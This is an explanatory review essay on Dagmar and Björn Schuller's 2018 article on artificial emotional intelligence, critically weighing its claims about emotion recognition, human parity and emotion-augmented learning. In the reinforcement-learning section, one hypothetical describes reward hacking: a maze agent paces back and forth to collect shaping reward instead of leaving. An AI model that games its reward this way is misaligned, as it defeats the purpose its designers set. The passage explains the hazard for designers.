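# "The Age of Artificial Emotional Intelligence" by Dagmar Schuller and Björn Schuller (2018)

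## The article and what it means by emotional intelligence

*The Age of Artificial Emotional Intelligence* is an article by Dagmar Schuller and Björn Schuller on how computers might recognise emotion, express it and use it in their own processing. They call the combined ability artificial emotional intelligence, or AEI. The article appeared in September 2018 in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineering association IEEE (volume 51, number 9, pages 38 to 46).

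The article belongs to affective computing, the research field that builds systems which detect, simulate or respond to emotion. Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab named the field in 1995, but in 1978 John Williamson had already patented a device for judging a speaker's emotional state from the voice. Picard held that emotion is necessary for both rational thinking and creativity. She concluded that computers need at least to recognise and express emotion if they are to interact naturally with people. (The research institute SRI quotes Picard's passage on this in *Part one*, its introduction to emotional AI.) Schuller and Schuller start from the same premise but ask for more than recognition and expression.

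Their article was one of several in an issue on the future of AI. The magazine's editor in chief, Sumi Helal (2018), introduced the issue in *The Expanding Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, promising "incredible opportunities as well as some troubling challenges". Other articles in the issue, listed on the bibliographic site researchr, covered "anthropomorphic" machine learning and AI that people can understand. This setting helps to explain why Schuller and Schuller wrote an overview for computing professionals in general and reported no experiment of their own. The overview has 25 references and refers to many films, mentioning characters such as HAL 9000 and Samantha, the operating system in *Her*.

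### The authors and their company

Björn Schuller is a computer scientist and a central figure in the field the article surveys. In 2018 he held chairs at Imperial College London and the University of Augsburg and edited *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, which is the field's main journal according to the article. He had also been president of the field's professional association and had started its first open competition in emotion recognition in 2009. Dagmar Schuller had a background in business. According to Falling Walls, a science foundation in Berlin, she studied economics and law and worked as a management consultant at Ernst & Young.

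Dagmar and Björn Schuller co-founded audEERING, a company near Munich that sells software for analysing sound, above all the emotion in speech. When the article was published, she was its chief executive and he was its chief scientific officer. The company grew out of the Technical University of Munich in 2012. In a Munich Startup interview from about 2018, *Intelligent language analysis will enable social human-machine interaction*, Dagmar Schuller said that one of its products could identify more than 50 emotions from a few seconds of audio. Call centres were among the company's markets. Spitch (2017), a Swiss speech-recognition firm, announced a joint product with audEERING that analyses a caller's emotions during the conversation and gives the human agent instant feedback.

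The article names audEERING, together with Affectiva and Realeyes, among the emotion recognition start-ups that had become "million-dollar organizations" in a rapidly growing market. Readers could see that both authors were affiliated with audEERING, because the company is listed under their names and in their biographical notes. The article has no separate statement of interests, but in a later review of research on emotion in the voice, both authors declared their executive posts at audEERING as a potential conflict of interest.

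audEERING made its money from emotion recognition, so the Schullers' interest in the company bears most directly on the article's favourable account of how well recognition works, including the claim that machines had nearly matched people at it. It bears less on the argument for building emotion into a machine's own learning, which audEERING does not seem to have been selling. Dagmar Schuller was still chief executive when the robotics company Agile Robots (2025) announced that it had bought a majority of audEERING. TUM's profile page *Prof. Dr. Björn Schuller*, which records his move to a Munich chair in 2023, still lists him as the company's chief scientific officer.

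### The thesis

On the last full page, Schuller and Schuller make their central claim that AEI should be "a core piece of AI rather than a garnish", which they present as the main novelty of their perspective. They object that developers treat emotion as an add-on for particular uses, each in isolation. They want it embedded throughout, with one field uniting the recognition, generation and application of emotion, which separate sub-disciplines had pursued. To do this, researchers would have to decide which emotion concepts to put into a system, how those should change as the system evaluates its surroundings and its own state, and what should follow from each change.

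The article makes two proposals, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first, that a system which talks to people should handle recognition and expression of emotion together, is quite plausible. The second, that emotion belongs at the core of AI in general, is a much stronger claim. A program that schedules freight trains doesn't need to read anyone's mood or console anyone, so the case for giving it emotion-like processes rests entirely on whether they would make it better at scheduling.

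### Emotional intelligence in people and machines

Schuller and Schuller trace the term "emotional intelligence" to a 1964 paper by Michael Beldoch and define it by what its possessor can do:

- recognise emotions, both other people's and one's own;
- generate emotions and adapt them;
- apply emotional information in reaching goals and solving problems.

All of these abilities require telling one emotion from another. Schuller and Schuller don't give a one-sentence definition of artificial emotional intelligence (AEI). It is the result of giving these abilities to a machine.

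The list closely resembles the standard definition in psychology, which the article does not cite. In *Emotional Intelligence*, Salovey and Mayer (1990) defined the concept as the ability to monitor one's own and others' emotions, to tell them apart, and to use the information to guide thought and action. They divided the skills involved into appraising and expressing emotion, regulating it in oneself and others, and using it. Schuller and Schuller mention only generating and adapting emotions, so their definition omits the skill of changing how someone else feels, which would surely be useful in a call centre.

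Applying the idea of emotional intelligence to machines also changes whose goals it serves. Salovey and Mayer had in mind a person using feelings "to motivate, plan, and achieve in one's life". A machine's owner or designer sets its goals, and the article's definition leaves open whether these match the goals of the person whose emotions the machine reads.

AEI is also broader than "emotional AI" in the everyday sense. According to Naratek's *AI with EQ*, people usually use that phrase for systems that only recognise emotion.

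### Why a machine would need it

Schuller and Schuller argue that emotion is useful to humans and other mammals, rejecting the view an engineer might take that it is "noise" that gets in the way of good planning and clear communication. Emotion helps them survive, as in the fight-or-flight response, and is their main source of motivation. It directly affects memory and learning, and it guides attention. By serving as reward and punishment, it helps with decisions. It also helps an animal move from exploration, trying out new options, to exploitation, sticking with the best option found so far. Emotion is also a large part of communication, though designers of spoken dialogue systems had largely neglected it.

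Some of the support comes from neuroscience research on the amygdala, a brain structure that researchers consistently associate with emotion. According to the article, the amygdala evaluates incoming stimuli, shifts attention towards those with emotional associations, and probably stores the links between stimuli and emotional responses. Emotional arousal also releases norepinephrine, a chemical messenger that strengthens memory. Schuller and Schuller acknowledge that they treat the amygdala as a single unit although its structure is complex. They are less careful when they write, several times, of the amygdala "and with it, emotion", as if evidence about one were automatically evidence about the other.

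For most of the psychological roles, the article cites only two works, a 1977 textbook by Carroll Izard and a 1998 paper by Barbara Fredrickson on positive emotions. The roles themselves are not very controversial, but the inference from them to machines is weaker. Mammals use emotion to direct attention and assign reward, but this does not show that a computer must do the same, and engineers have given programs attention, memory and reward signals without calling any of them emotions. In communication, however, the need comes from the human, who has emotions whatever the machine is made of. The list therefore gives a good reason for machines to recognise and express emotion when they deal with people, but only a suggestive one for building emotion into their internal workings. The article's direct evidence for building it in has to come from the learning experiments it reviews.

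### Recognition, generation and augmentation

Schuller and Schuller divide AEI into three "building blocks". To see how they differ, suppose a customer rings a company about a bill that is wrong for the third time, and an automated voice assistant answers.

Emotion recognition means estimating an emotional state from signals such as voice, words, face, posture or heart rate. The assistant detects the caller's loud, clipped speech and the phrase "for the third time" and computes that the caller is probably angry. Recognition ends with that estimate and doesn't include choosing a response. In the Spitch product, software recognizes the emotion and a human agent decides how to respond.

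Emotion generation means producing speech, text, a face or a movement that expresses an emotion. The assistant answers in a slow, warm voice and apologizes for the repeated mistake. It could do this without recognizing any emotion if its designers had given it a soothing voice for every call.

Emotion augmentation means using emotion, or principles taken from it, to steer the system's own learning, planning or choice of action. Suppose the assistant keeps an internal variable, something like frustration, that rises each time a fix fails. On this call the variable is high, so the assistant drops its sales script, puts the bill first and searches a wider range of remedies than usual. The caller may notice only that the problem gets solved. Augmentation does not need a caller, since a robot alone in a laboratory could use the same kind of variable to decide when to abandon a failing strategy.

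Augmentation, the last block, is loosely defined. Schuller and Schuller count dialogue systems that adjust to the user's emotion as early examples, along with video games that change their state according to the player's mood. By that standard, a simple rule such as "if the caller is angry, transfer the call" might qualify, although the machine has nothing resembling an emotion of its own. Most of their other examples do involve internal variables with names like anxiety or confidence. The idea was not new in 2018, since Salovey and Mayer had noted in 1990 that AI researchers were considering emotion as a way to "prioritize and direct" a computer's processing. According to the article, however, researchers had done far less work on augmentation than on recognition and generation.

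### How to describe an emotion

Before a machine can detect or produce anger, its designers need a way to represent it. Early systems mostly used categories, the best known being the psychologist Paul Ekman's six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Categories are easy to understand and to label, but Schuller and Schuller object that they often oversimplify real emotion and cover too little of it. If the caller with the wrong bill is also tired, sarcastic and slightly embarrassed about shouting, the label "anger" leaves that out.

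The alternative is to place each emotion on continuous scales, usually arousal (how activated the person is), valence (how pleasant the state is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). In the article's example, fear combines high arousal, negative valence and low dominance. Psychologists usually place anger at high arousal and negative valence too, but with high dominance. A system that measured only arousal and valence would therefore have trouble telling an angry caller from a frightened one, and the two need different treatment.

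Designers can also combine categories and scales. A category can become a region in the space that the scales define, or a scale of its own (more or less angry). Some systems attach several category labels to the same moment. audEERING has used both vocabularies. Dagmar Schuller spoke to Munich Startup of more than 50 emotions, while Agile Robots describes the technology in terms of arousal and valence. Another approach, common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, starts from appraisal, the evaluation of a situation against one's goals. The designer describes what causes the emotion, for example that the bill is wrong, someone else is to blame, and the mistake can be put right.

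Emotions also change over time, and the signals that carry them arrive at very different rates. A microphone takes more than 8,000 readings a second, while a video camera usually takes fewer than 100. Systems that track emotion continuously have to compromise, typically producing a new estimate every one to ten seconds.

### Felt and perceived, internal and external

Schuller and Schuller also distinguish felt emotion, which a person reports, from perceived emotion, which observers judge the person to feel. They write that researchers usually assess perceived emotion in addition to felt emotion. The two can differ, since a furious caller may stay polite and a call-centre agent may sound cheerful because the job requires it. Software trained on observers' labels learns to predict observers' judgements, so a high score on that task does not show that it can identify what the person feels. The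 article also lists other aspects a system could model, such as how far someone is acting or suppressing an emotion and whether they mean to, but does not explore them.

Schuller and Schuller draw a parallel distinction for machines. A machine's internal emotion is the emotion-like state that affects its processing, and its external emotion is the one it displays. In the example, the assistant's frustration variable is high while its voice stays calm. They suggest that an AI could "suppress its emotion" in this way. They put words like "feels" in quotation marks when writing about machines, and the parallel with people is incomplete. We learn what people feel mainly from what they report, whereas an engineer can read the value of a variable, but that value does not show that the machine feels anything.

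The article uses "external" in two senses, which can mislead. It can describe an emotion that is on display, like the assistant's calm voice, or one that belongs to someone else, like the caller's anger. The article uses the second sense when it describes the emotion to be recognised as usually external to the AI.

Schuller and Schuller concede that in 2018 the recognition and generation of a machine's own internal emotion was largely a "blank spot" in the literature. Their definition of emotional intelligence includes the ability to recognise one's own emotions as well as other people's, so the systems they surveyed mostly met only the part about other people's emotions.

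## Recognising and expressing emotion: performance and expected uses

Schuller and Schuller wrote in 2018 that human parity in emotion recognition, meaning performance as good as people's, was "partially met or about to be met", even outside the laboratory. This is the article's strongest statement about performance, and at least one later paper has repeated it as fact.

### How the systems worked

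In older systems, engineers decided what the computer should measure. For speech, a program cut the recording into short frames, computed properties such as pitch and loudness for each one, and reduced them to statistics such as averages and extremes. Björn Schuller's May 2018 review, *Speech Emotion Recognition*, lists competitions that used 384 such features in 2009 and 6,373 in 2013. A learning algorithm then worked out which combinations of features went with which emotion label. Researchers made the labels by combining the votes or ratings of human raters, usually five or more.

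By 2018 researchers were moving to end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns what to measure directly from the raw signal and the labels. The early gains were uneven. Schuller's review gives scores for one set of French internet calls, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the raters and 0 means none. Hand-designed features scored 0.648 for arousal and 0.375 for valence. An end-to-end network did better on arousal (0.686) but worse on valence (0.261). Another method, which sorts snippets of sound into a vocabulary of "audio words" and counts them, beat both with 0.753 for arousal and 0.430 for valence.

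All of these methods did much better on arousal than on valence, which is typical for the voice. Aroused speakers tend to talk faster, louder and at a higher pitch, as Gunes and Schuller report in *Categorical and dimensional affect analysis in continuous input* (2013). A computer can measure those changes easily, but delight and rage can both produce them. Smiles and words such as "great" and "lovely" show more clearly whether the state is pleasant. Systems that combine voice, face and words can therefore make up for the weaknesses of each.

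Emotion generation had changed less. Programs for emotional speech and animated faces mostly followed hand-written rules, such as making a joyful voice faster and higher. These rules need no training data, but a network needs many labelled recordings of emotional speech to learn to sound joyful, and the scarcity of such recordings probably explains much of the lag. Schuller and Schuller saw a shift towards deep learning here too, including the use of WaveNet, a network that generates raw audio.

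Most dialogue systems also used hand-written rules to decide how to respond to an emotion. *Artificial (Emotional) Intelligence*, a Communications of the ACM news feature from about the same time, describes telephone help lines that might transfer an angry caller to a human but could not calm the caller down. Schuller and Schuller claimed that emotion generation was good enough for real applications, but not that it matched human performance.

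### Had recognition reached human parity?

To show that a machine performs as well as people, researchers need a correct answer for each recording and must score both against it in the same way. If the claim extends to everyday life, the recordings must come from everyday life too. Schuller and Schuller based their claim on the field's "benchmarks and competitions" and cited two surveys.

The surveys are a weak basis for claims about how machines compare with people. Gunes and Schuller concentrate on work from 2009 to 2012 and never compare a machine's score with a person's on the same task. Such a comparison requires a way to derive the correct answer from several raters and a choice of metric, and they treat both as open problems. Some of the results they review were also poor. One group tried to track the emotions of improvising actors from their voices and body movements, but its estimates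 of valence had a correlation close to zero with the raters' judgements.

*A survey of multimodal sentiment analysis* (Soleymani, 2017) covers the related task of estimating whether someone's attitude is positive or negative, for example towards a product in a video review. Even a perfect score on this task would not show that a machine can tell anger from fear as well as a person can.

In a review published four months before the joint article, Björn Schuller tabulated the results of the main speech competitions and noted that "there simply is no perception study available on these sets", meaning that nobody had measured how well people do on them. He thought this would be hard to measure fairly, because a small group of raters had set the answers and new listeners would probably hear some recordings differently. He still judged that the technology was "reaching closer to human performance",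 but gave no human figure.

The scores in his table do not look like near-parity either. They are baselines, the organisers' own results that entrants were supposed to beat, and they use the voice alone. In the 2014 Emotion in the Wild competition, which used film clips despite its name, the baseline identified the right emotion out of seven about 27% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The winners presumably did better, as did systems that could also see the face, and people might find such clips difficult too. The evidence that Schuller and Schuller cited did not establish that machines matched people on any task in 2018, though they may well have done so on some.

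Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) repeat the claim without its hedges in the introduction to *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. They write that automatic emotion recognition is "now on par with human-level accuracy, even with naturalistic stimuli", and cite only the 2018 article for this.

### Agreeing with observers and knowing what someone feels

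Even with a human score, it matters what the correct answers represent. Suppose three observers label the emotion in five calls to a help line, and the majority label counts as correct. The callers also report what they felt. A program and a fourth observer label the same calls, and the fourth observer supplies the human score. The labels in this example are invented.

| Call | Three observers | Majority label | Caller's report | Program | Fourth observer |
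|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | angry, angry, angry | angry | angry | angry | angry |
| 2 | angry, angry, afraid | angry | afraid | angry | afraid |
| 3 | calm, calm, angry | calm | angry | calm | calm |
| 4 | calm, calm, calm | calm | calm | calm | calm |
| 5 | afraid, afraid, angry | afraid | afraid | angry | angry |

The program matches the majority label on four calls and the fourth observer matches it on three, so the program's developers could truthfully report that it had beaten a human. But the program matches the callers' own reports on only two calls, while the observer matches them on three. The program is good at predicting what the first three observers will say, including their mistakes. In call 3, for example, it repeated the majority's error about a caller who was furious but polite.

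Self-reports aren't a perfect standard either. Schuller points out that nobody knows or remembers exactly what emotion they felt at a given moment.

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues objected more broadly to inferring emotion from faces. They reviewed the research and accepted that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But angry people often make other expressions, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Expressions also vary with culture and situation. A camera could therefore detect every scowl and still be a poor way to identify who is angry. Gunes and Schuller had already mentioned similar findings that people tend to smile when frustrated and that, in one study, the students who learned more smiled less.

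A developer can reply that they claim only to predict perceived emotion. Schuller took roughly this position a year before Barrett's review. He wrote that recognition "largely targets assessment of the expressed emotion, rather than the felt emotion", and described reading a person's actual emotion as a "moonshot challenge".

The reply is sound, but it excludes much of what a customer might want to buy. Perceived emotion is enough for an animated character that should react as a human listener would. But a doctor usually wants to know how the patient feels, and the impression the patient makes is only a clue to that. Cultural differences also remain a problem, since observers from another country may judge the same voice differently. Schuller found practically no system in 2018 that could adapt to these differences.

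### The 2021 forecast and later results

In a 2021 review of voice research, the Schullers predicted that machines would soon reach human parity in recognising emotion from speech, "not only for arousal recognition". The wording suggests that they thought machines had so far reached parity only for arousal, a narrower claim than the one they made in 2018. They also forecast that recognition from speech could become "superhuman". Machines would learn from vast amounts of unlabelled speech and from their own conversations with people, and so depend less on ambiguous human labels. Brain–computer interfaces might eventually supply labels closer to what the speaker felt. The Schullers gave no date beyond "soon" and the "near future".

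The psychologist Michael Kraus similarly told Communications of the ACM that computers would overtake people at judging emotions because they can process more signals at once. He had found that people judge emotions more accurately from a voice alone than with all their senses, which seem to distract them.

The forecast depends heavily on better labels. As long as the observers' majority vote defines the correct answer, a machine can be more accurate than an individual observer but not more accurate than the vote. Researchers would need another measure of feeling to show that a machine recognises what people feel better than humans do.

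A recent competition still used annotators' votes to label emotions. *MER 2025* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Björn Schuller, describes a task in which a system watches a short video of someone speaking and picks one of six labels: neutral, happy, angry, sad, surprised or worried. The clips come from 19 Chinese television series and two collections of conversations, so much of the emotion is acted. The organisers' best baseline combined voice, face and words and labelled 78.8% of the test clips correctly. It scored 78.6% on the official metric, weighted F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The best single-channel systems scored about 72% with the voice, 61% with the face and 54% with the words.

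The test clips were unusually clear. At least five annotators labelled each of 10,000 clips, and the organisers kept only the 2,026 on which at least 80% of them agreed on one of the six labels. The results for this task include no human score, but the selection rule allows a rough estimate. Annotators chose the "correct" label at least 80% of the time, slightly more often than the baseline did. The comparison favours the annotators, because their own votes set the answers, and the baseline was the score entrants were trying to beat. Even so, it gives no sign of superhuman recognition on clips whose emotion most people found fairly obvious.

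Human and machine judgement are becoming harder to separate, as another task in the same competition shows. In this task, a system can give any number of emotion labels without choosing from a fixed list. To set the correct answers, Lian and colleagues started with labels proposed by the previous year's six best teams. Annotators made the final decision by ticking the labels they accepted or adding their own, but machines had suggested many of the answers.

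Language models have a better-documented advantage over people on a different kind of task, though they did not start out ahead of other software. In *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?*, Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT slightly beat a specialised model at telling positive tweets from negative ones, but the specialised model was better at inferring personality or suicide risk from text.

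Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, five emotional intelligence tests that psychologists had written for people. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies. Every model beat the human average on every test. The researchers collected the models' answers in December 2024 and January 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

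This study does have a human score on the same questions, but the questions are written and multiple-choice. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must pick the emotion Alfonso most likely feels, which is relief. Others ask how best to handle one's own anger or a colleague's distress. The correct answers came from experts or psychological theories. A high score therefore shows that a model can reason about emotions as psychologists recommend, but not that it could hear relief in Alfonso's voice. Schlegel and colleagues did not use the section of one source test that covers recognising emotion from nonverbal cues.

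Two smaller reservations are that many of the human test-takers were students and that the questions for three of the tests are available online, so the models may have been trained on them. Such training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the models also scored 86% on an emotion regulation test whose questions are under copyright. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that the tests come from Western countries and that real conversations are more ambiguous than written scenarios. Within those limits, their result is good evidence that language models outperform the average person at reasoning about emotions described in words. The study does not test the Schullers' forecast, which was about speech.

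### What people would use it for

"The Age of Artificial Emotional Intelligence" (2018) names few uses: dialogue agents that would seem more natural, video games that respond to the player's mood, and retrieval and monitoring that take emotion into account. Consumer products were still sparse, and the public hardly knew of them. In 2021 the Schullers added call centres, job interviews and tracking one's own emotions through the day, which they described as all already common. They also expected uses in digital health and psychology.

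Dialogue agents have probably advanced the most. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions from an online forum received higher ratings for empathy than physicians' answers. Schuller and Schuller had expected progress to come from uniting the sub-disciplines of recognition, generation and application, but general-purpose language models acquired much of this ability without specific training in the psychology of emotion. These models work across topics, as the Schullers had hoped, though the evidence here concerns text and is of little use for judging performance with voices or faces.

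Call centres could buy the technology, and may have been using it, before the article appeared, since Spitch and audEERING announced their joint product in 2017. There is less evidence for its use in job interviews and self-tracking. The Schullers said these uses were common, but they gave no figures and sold software of this kind. According to Schlegel and colleagues, some workplace monitoring now exists in tools that advise managers on morale, using what employees say in conversational surveys.

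In health, much of the evidence comes from trials. Schlegel and colleagues describe robots that offer companionship and support, citing a pilot study with older adults. Schuller reports that a game that teaches autistic children how to show emotions had encouraging trials in three countries. In 2025, Schlegel and colleagues still described many emotion-aware applications as narrow, because conversational agents were often limited to particular topics and unable to adapt to individual users.

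Commercial games had started badly with *Truth or Lies*, released around 2010, which was supposed to detect lies from the player's voice. Its six reviews by professional critics averaged 28 out of 100. Retrieval is the hardest use to judge. Gunes and Schuller already cited research systems that selected videos according to the viewer's emotions, but companies that recommend films or music need not disclose whether they do the same.

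## Emotion inside the machine: better learning and real feeling

The claim that emotion belongs at the core of AI depends mainly on emotion augmentation. Schuller and Schuller saw "huge potential" in it for machine learning. They expected programs with emotion-like processes to learn faster, need less computation and perhaps find better solutions. They sorted the existing attempts into four classes. Many of their examples come from *Emotion-Augmented Machine Learning* (Strömfelt, Zhang and Schuller, 2017), an overview that Björn Schuller co-wrote.

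| Class | Example | What plays the part of emotion | Rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Emotional backpropagation | "Anxiety" and "confidence" settings during training | Conventional neural network |
| Reinforcement learning | An agent that appraises its situation | Internal reward from the appraisal | Standard reinforcement-learning agent |
| Models of brain anatomy | BELBIC, a controller for engineering tasks | Simplified models of brain areas linked to emotion | Standard industrial (PID) and non-linear controllers |
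| Cognitive architectures | Simulated robots that look for food and water | An added "emotional circuit" | Robots without the circuit |

### Anxiety and confidence in a neural network

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next. In the usual method, backpropagation, the program measures the error in the output, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and changes the weights to reduce the error. A setting called the learning rate controls how much of the latest correction to apply, and another, called momentum, controls how much of the previous change to repeat.

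The engineer Adnan Khashman (2008), in *A Modified Backpropagation Learning Algorithm With Added Emotional Coefficients*, gave a face-recognition network some additional "emotional" weights. They carry one extra input, the average value of the whole image, which is roughly its brightness. Strömfelt and colleagues state the rule for changing such a weight, which in simplified notation is:

change = μ × error × image average + k × previous change

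Here μ is the network's anxiety and k is its confidence. Both lie between 0 and 1, and k = 1 − μ. Anxiety rises when the network receives new images and depends on how large its errors are.

Suppose the error signal is 0.5, the image average is 0.4 and the previous change was 0.1. An anxious network with μ = 0.8 changes the weight by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. A confident network with μ = 0.2 changes it by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. The current error contributes 0.16 to the anxious network's change but only 0.04 to the confident network's, most of which comes from the previous change.

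This is the standard formula, with μ as the learning rate and k as the momentum. Because the two add up to 1, it is a running average of recent corrections. If the correction stayed at 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), both networks would eventually change the weight by 0.2 at each step, and the anxious one would reach that amount sooner. "Anxiety" therefore measures how quickly earlier corrections lose their influence. Strömfelt and colleagues describe it as slowing learning on new tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

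Unlike textbook backpropagation, the method adjusts its settings in response to novelty and error during training, and it gives the network each image's average brightness as an extra input. Either change could help, but neither requires the idea of emotion. Engineers often vary the learning rate during training, and average brightness is an ordinary image feature. A good test would give the comparison network the same extra input and a learning rate that falls as its errors fall.

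Khashman compared the emotional network with a conventional neural network, and did so again in *Application of an emotional neural network to facial recognition* (2008), using faces at different angles and contrast levels. Strömfelt and colleagues report that the emotional network recognised more faces and ran faster after training, but they mention no test that separates the effect of the extra input from the effect of the changing settings. The greater speed is puzzling because the rule above operates only during training.

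A later version added an "impression" that could raise or lower anxiety, with darker images making a bad impression. It identified blood cells better than the earlier versions, though it also included other changes. It is hard to see how the darkness of a blood cell image relates to anxiety in the psychological sense.

The method could still be useful, since biology can suggest a good algorithm even when the mathematics is familiar. Schuller and Schuller themselves note that the method resembles attention mechanisms in deep learning. But the label "emotion" does not explain any improvement in its results.

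### Reward before the goal

The argument for emotion is more intuitive in reinforcement learning. There, the program, or agent, may receive its reward only at the end of a task. In a maze, it may make hundreds of moves before it stumbles on the exit, and until then it cannot tell good moves from bad ones.

An appraisal can fill the gap. Suppose the exit is worth 10 points. After every move, the agent also evaluates its situation against its goal, adding 1 point of internal reward if it has moved closer and subtracting 1 point if it has moved further away. It can now start learning after its first move. In emotional terms, gaining a point corresponds to pleasure and losing one to disappointment.

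Some necessary moves, such as opening a door, don't bring the agent closer to the exit, so they earn nothing and the agent may undervalue them. "Mood" addresses this by making the emotional reward last. If half of the previous move's internal reward carries over, opening the door after a step forward earns 0.5 points.

Strömfelt and colleagues report that Marinier and Laird tested an agent of this general kind. It learned faster than a standard agent that received a reward only at the end of each run, and adding mood sped up its learning further. They explain that emotion supplied a constant reward, which is plausible. However, reinforcement learning researchers have long used extra rewards for progress, called "reward shaping", without treating them as emotions. If the appraisal measures progress, it also gives the agent information that the standard agent lacks.

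Extra rewards can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. If the designer of the maze agent rewarded progress but forgot to penalise setbacks, the agent could collect more reward by pacing back and forth than by leaving the maze. Appraisal theory may help a designer choose sensible internal rewards, but the designer still has to check that they serve the task.

Other systems in this class use emotion to choose actions. In one foraging experiment, frustration determined when a robot switched between two ways of navigating, or between looking for water and looking for food. Frustration does much the same for people in everyday life. A rule for abandoning a failing strategy is clearly useful, but that doesn't show that frustration works better than an ordinary counter of failed attempts.

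### How strong is the evidence?

Schuller and Schuller report that emotional methods "repeatedly" outperformed other methods. They write that all their examples of cognitive architectures proved superior in the studies that introduced them. Even if accurate, this is weak evidence, because inventors choose the tasks, tune their own method and rarely publish results in which it does worse.

It also seems overstated. One of the examples is Yuppy, a robot that learned to be wary of people after someone carrying its favourite pink bone disciplined it. Strömfelt and colleagues describe this as a demonstration of emotional conditioning. They mention no non-emotional rival for Yuppy or for LIDA, another of the examples.

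When the anatomical models were compared with other methods, it was mostly with multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, and ANFIS, a system that combines neural networks with fuzzy logic. Many of these comparisons set a low bar, since deep learning had overtaken both methods on many tasks by 2018. *A Winner-Take-All Approach to Emotional Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Property* by Lotfi and Akbarzadeh-T. (2015) reports a broader test, which covers twelve public classification datasets, a face-recognition problem and wind power forecasts, among other tasks. The emotional network was often more accurate or simpler than the alternatives. But Lotfi and Akbarzadeh-T. had also developed several of the earlier anatomical models, so this was not an independent check.

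Hydrologists have since used emotional networks to predict river flow from rainfall and reported better results than with ordinary networks. This suggests that the methods can work outside their inventors' laboratories, at least on fairly small forecasting problems.

Landi, Rodrigues and Chinnici (2026), in *Emotional regulation improves deep learning-based image classification*, tried a different method on modern image networks. They first trained a network to predict the emotion that a picture arouses. Then they trained two classifiers, an ordinary one and one that also received the emotional network's features, and combined their predictions. In one experiment, accuracy at sorting small photographs into 100 categories rose from just under 78% to just over 80% with the older network, ResNet-50, and from about 85% to 86% with a stronger one, a vision transformer.

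The details suggest that emotion contributed little to the gain. The predicted emotion was supposed to determine how much weight each classifier received, but in the best ResNet version of that experiment, the weights stayed at 0.5 for all seven emotions, so the system averaged the two classifiers for every picture. When Landi and colleagues fixed the weights so that the emotion did choose between the classifiers, the gain shrank to about half a percentage point at most. Averaging two networks often improves accuracy even without emotion, so the fair comparison is with a pair of ordinary networks, but the reported gains are over a single one.

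Hernández-Marcos and Ros (2024) also describe the progress as limited. In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, they write that emotion has had little impact even in reinforcement learning, where it had shown some potential. They object that designers usually program a narrow set of emotions in advance.

In their own experiment, Hernández-Marcos and Ros took an agent that had already learned to land a simulated spacecraft. They looked for recurring patterns in its recent rewards and its predictions of future reward, found eight, and matched them to seven emotions. For example, they counted low rewards with low predictions as distress. This method avoids choosing the patterns by hand, but the agent could already land, so the emotions do not explain its skill.

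Lack of research attention no longer explains the thin evidence well. Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence*, classified 298 studies and put 25% under "affective cognition", against 32% under recognising emotion and 30% under expressing it. Affective cognition is broader than augmentation because it includes reasoning about other people's emotions.

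### Björn Schuller's later position

By 2025, Björn Schuller was defending a narrower claim in *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey he co-authored. The survey uses AEI to mean recognising, interpreting and responding to emotion. It introduces the term artificial emotion for emotion-like states that affect a system's own representations and decisions, which is close to what the 2018 article calls augmentation.

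In the survey, Li and colleagues conclude that whether a machine needs emotion depends on its purpose. They write, "If we only need efficient tools, emotion is likely unnecessary", and add that it may even make narrow systems less efficient. They consider a regulated form of emotion "likely indispensable" for autonomous, socially embedded artificial general intelligence (AGI). On this view, the freight scheduler, which was the hard case for putting emotion at the core of all AI, probably doesn't need it.

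Some of the experiments they cite are encouraging. Affective GWR, a network that uses emotion to select which memories to keep, scored 51.1% on clips from the Emotion in the Wild competition, compared with 46.1% for a version without the emotional component. On a second dataset, it scored 89.3% against 80.0%. When a language model retrieved a character's memories by emotional similarity as well as by meaning, its accuracy on a test of the character's personality type rose from 37.5% to 50%.

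These are real comparisons, but the competition clips test emotion recognition and the other test concerns personality, so it isn't surprising that information about emotion helps. The 2018 paper's thesis requires gains on tasks unrelated to emotion.

Li and colleagues also rate the maturity of each technique. The only one they call mature is emotion generation, which produces text or speech to match an emotion label. They rate turning a task's stakes into emotion-like signals as "early", meaning a prototype from a single laboratory that nobody has independently replicated. Their example is a humanoid robot that moves more cautiously as its battery runs down. They found no agreed metrics for comparing emotional components across tasks and no complete system that combines appraisal, memory, planning, expression and learning in an open-ended setting.

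One objection Schuller and Schuller record is that extra emotional components add complexity and computation. In one robot assembly task, people liked a robot that apologised and showed emotion, but it took much longer than a neutral one. A machine with negative emotions might also focus on them instead of its task.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is the simplest counterexample, because nobody designed it to have emotions. Yet Li and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that a machine's equivalent of emotion consists of internal cost signals and predictions of outcomes. AlphaGo constantly estimated its chance of winning, so by LeCun's standard it arguably had something like an emotion and would be a supporting case instead.

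The thesis depends heavily on how emotion is defined. If every internal signal of value counts as emotion, nearly all reinforcement-learning systems already have it at their core, and the proposal offers nothing new. If emotion means something more specific, such as anxiety, mood or appraisal, the proposal is interesting but has little evidence behind it.

### Emotion concepts inside language models

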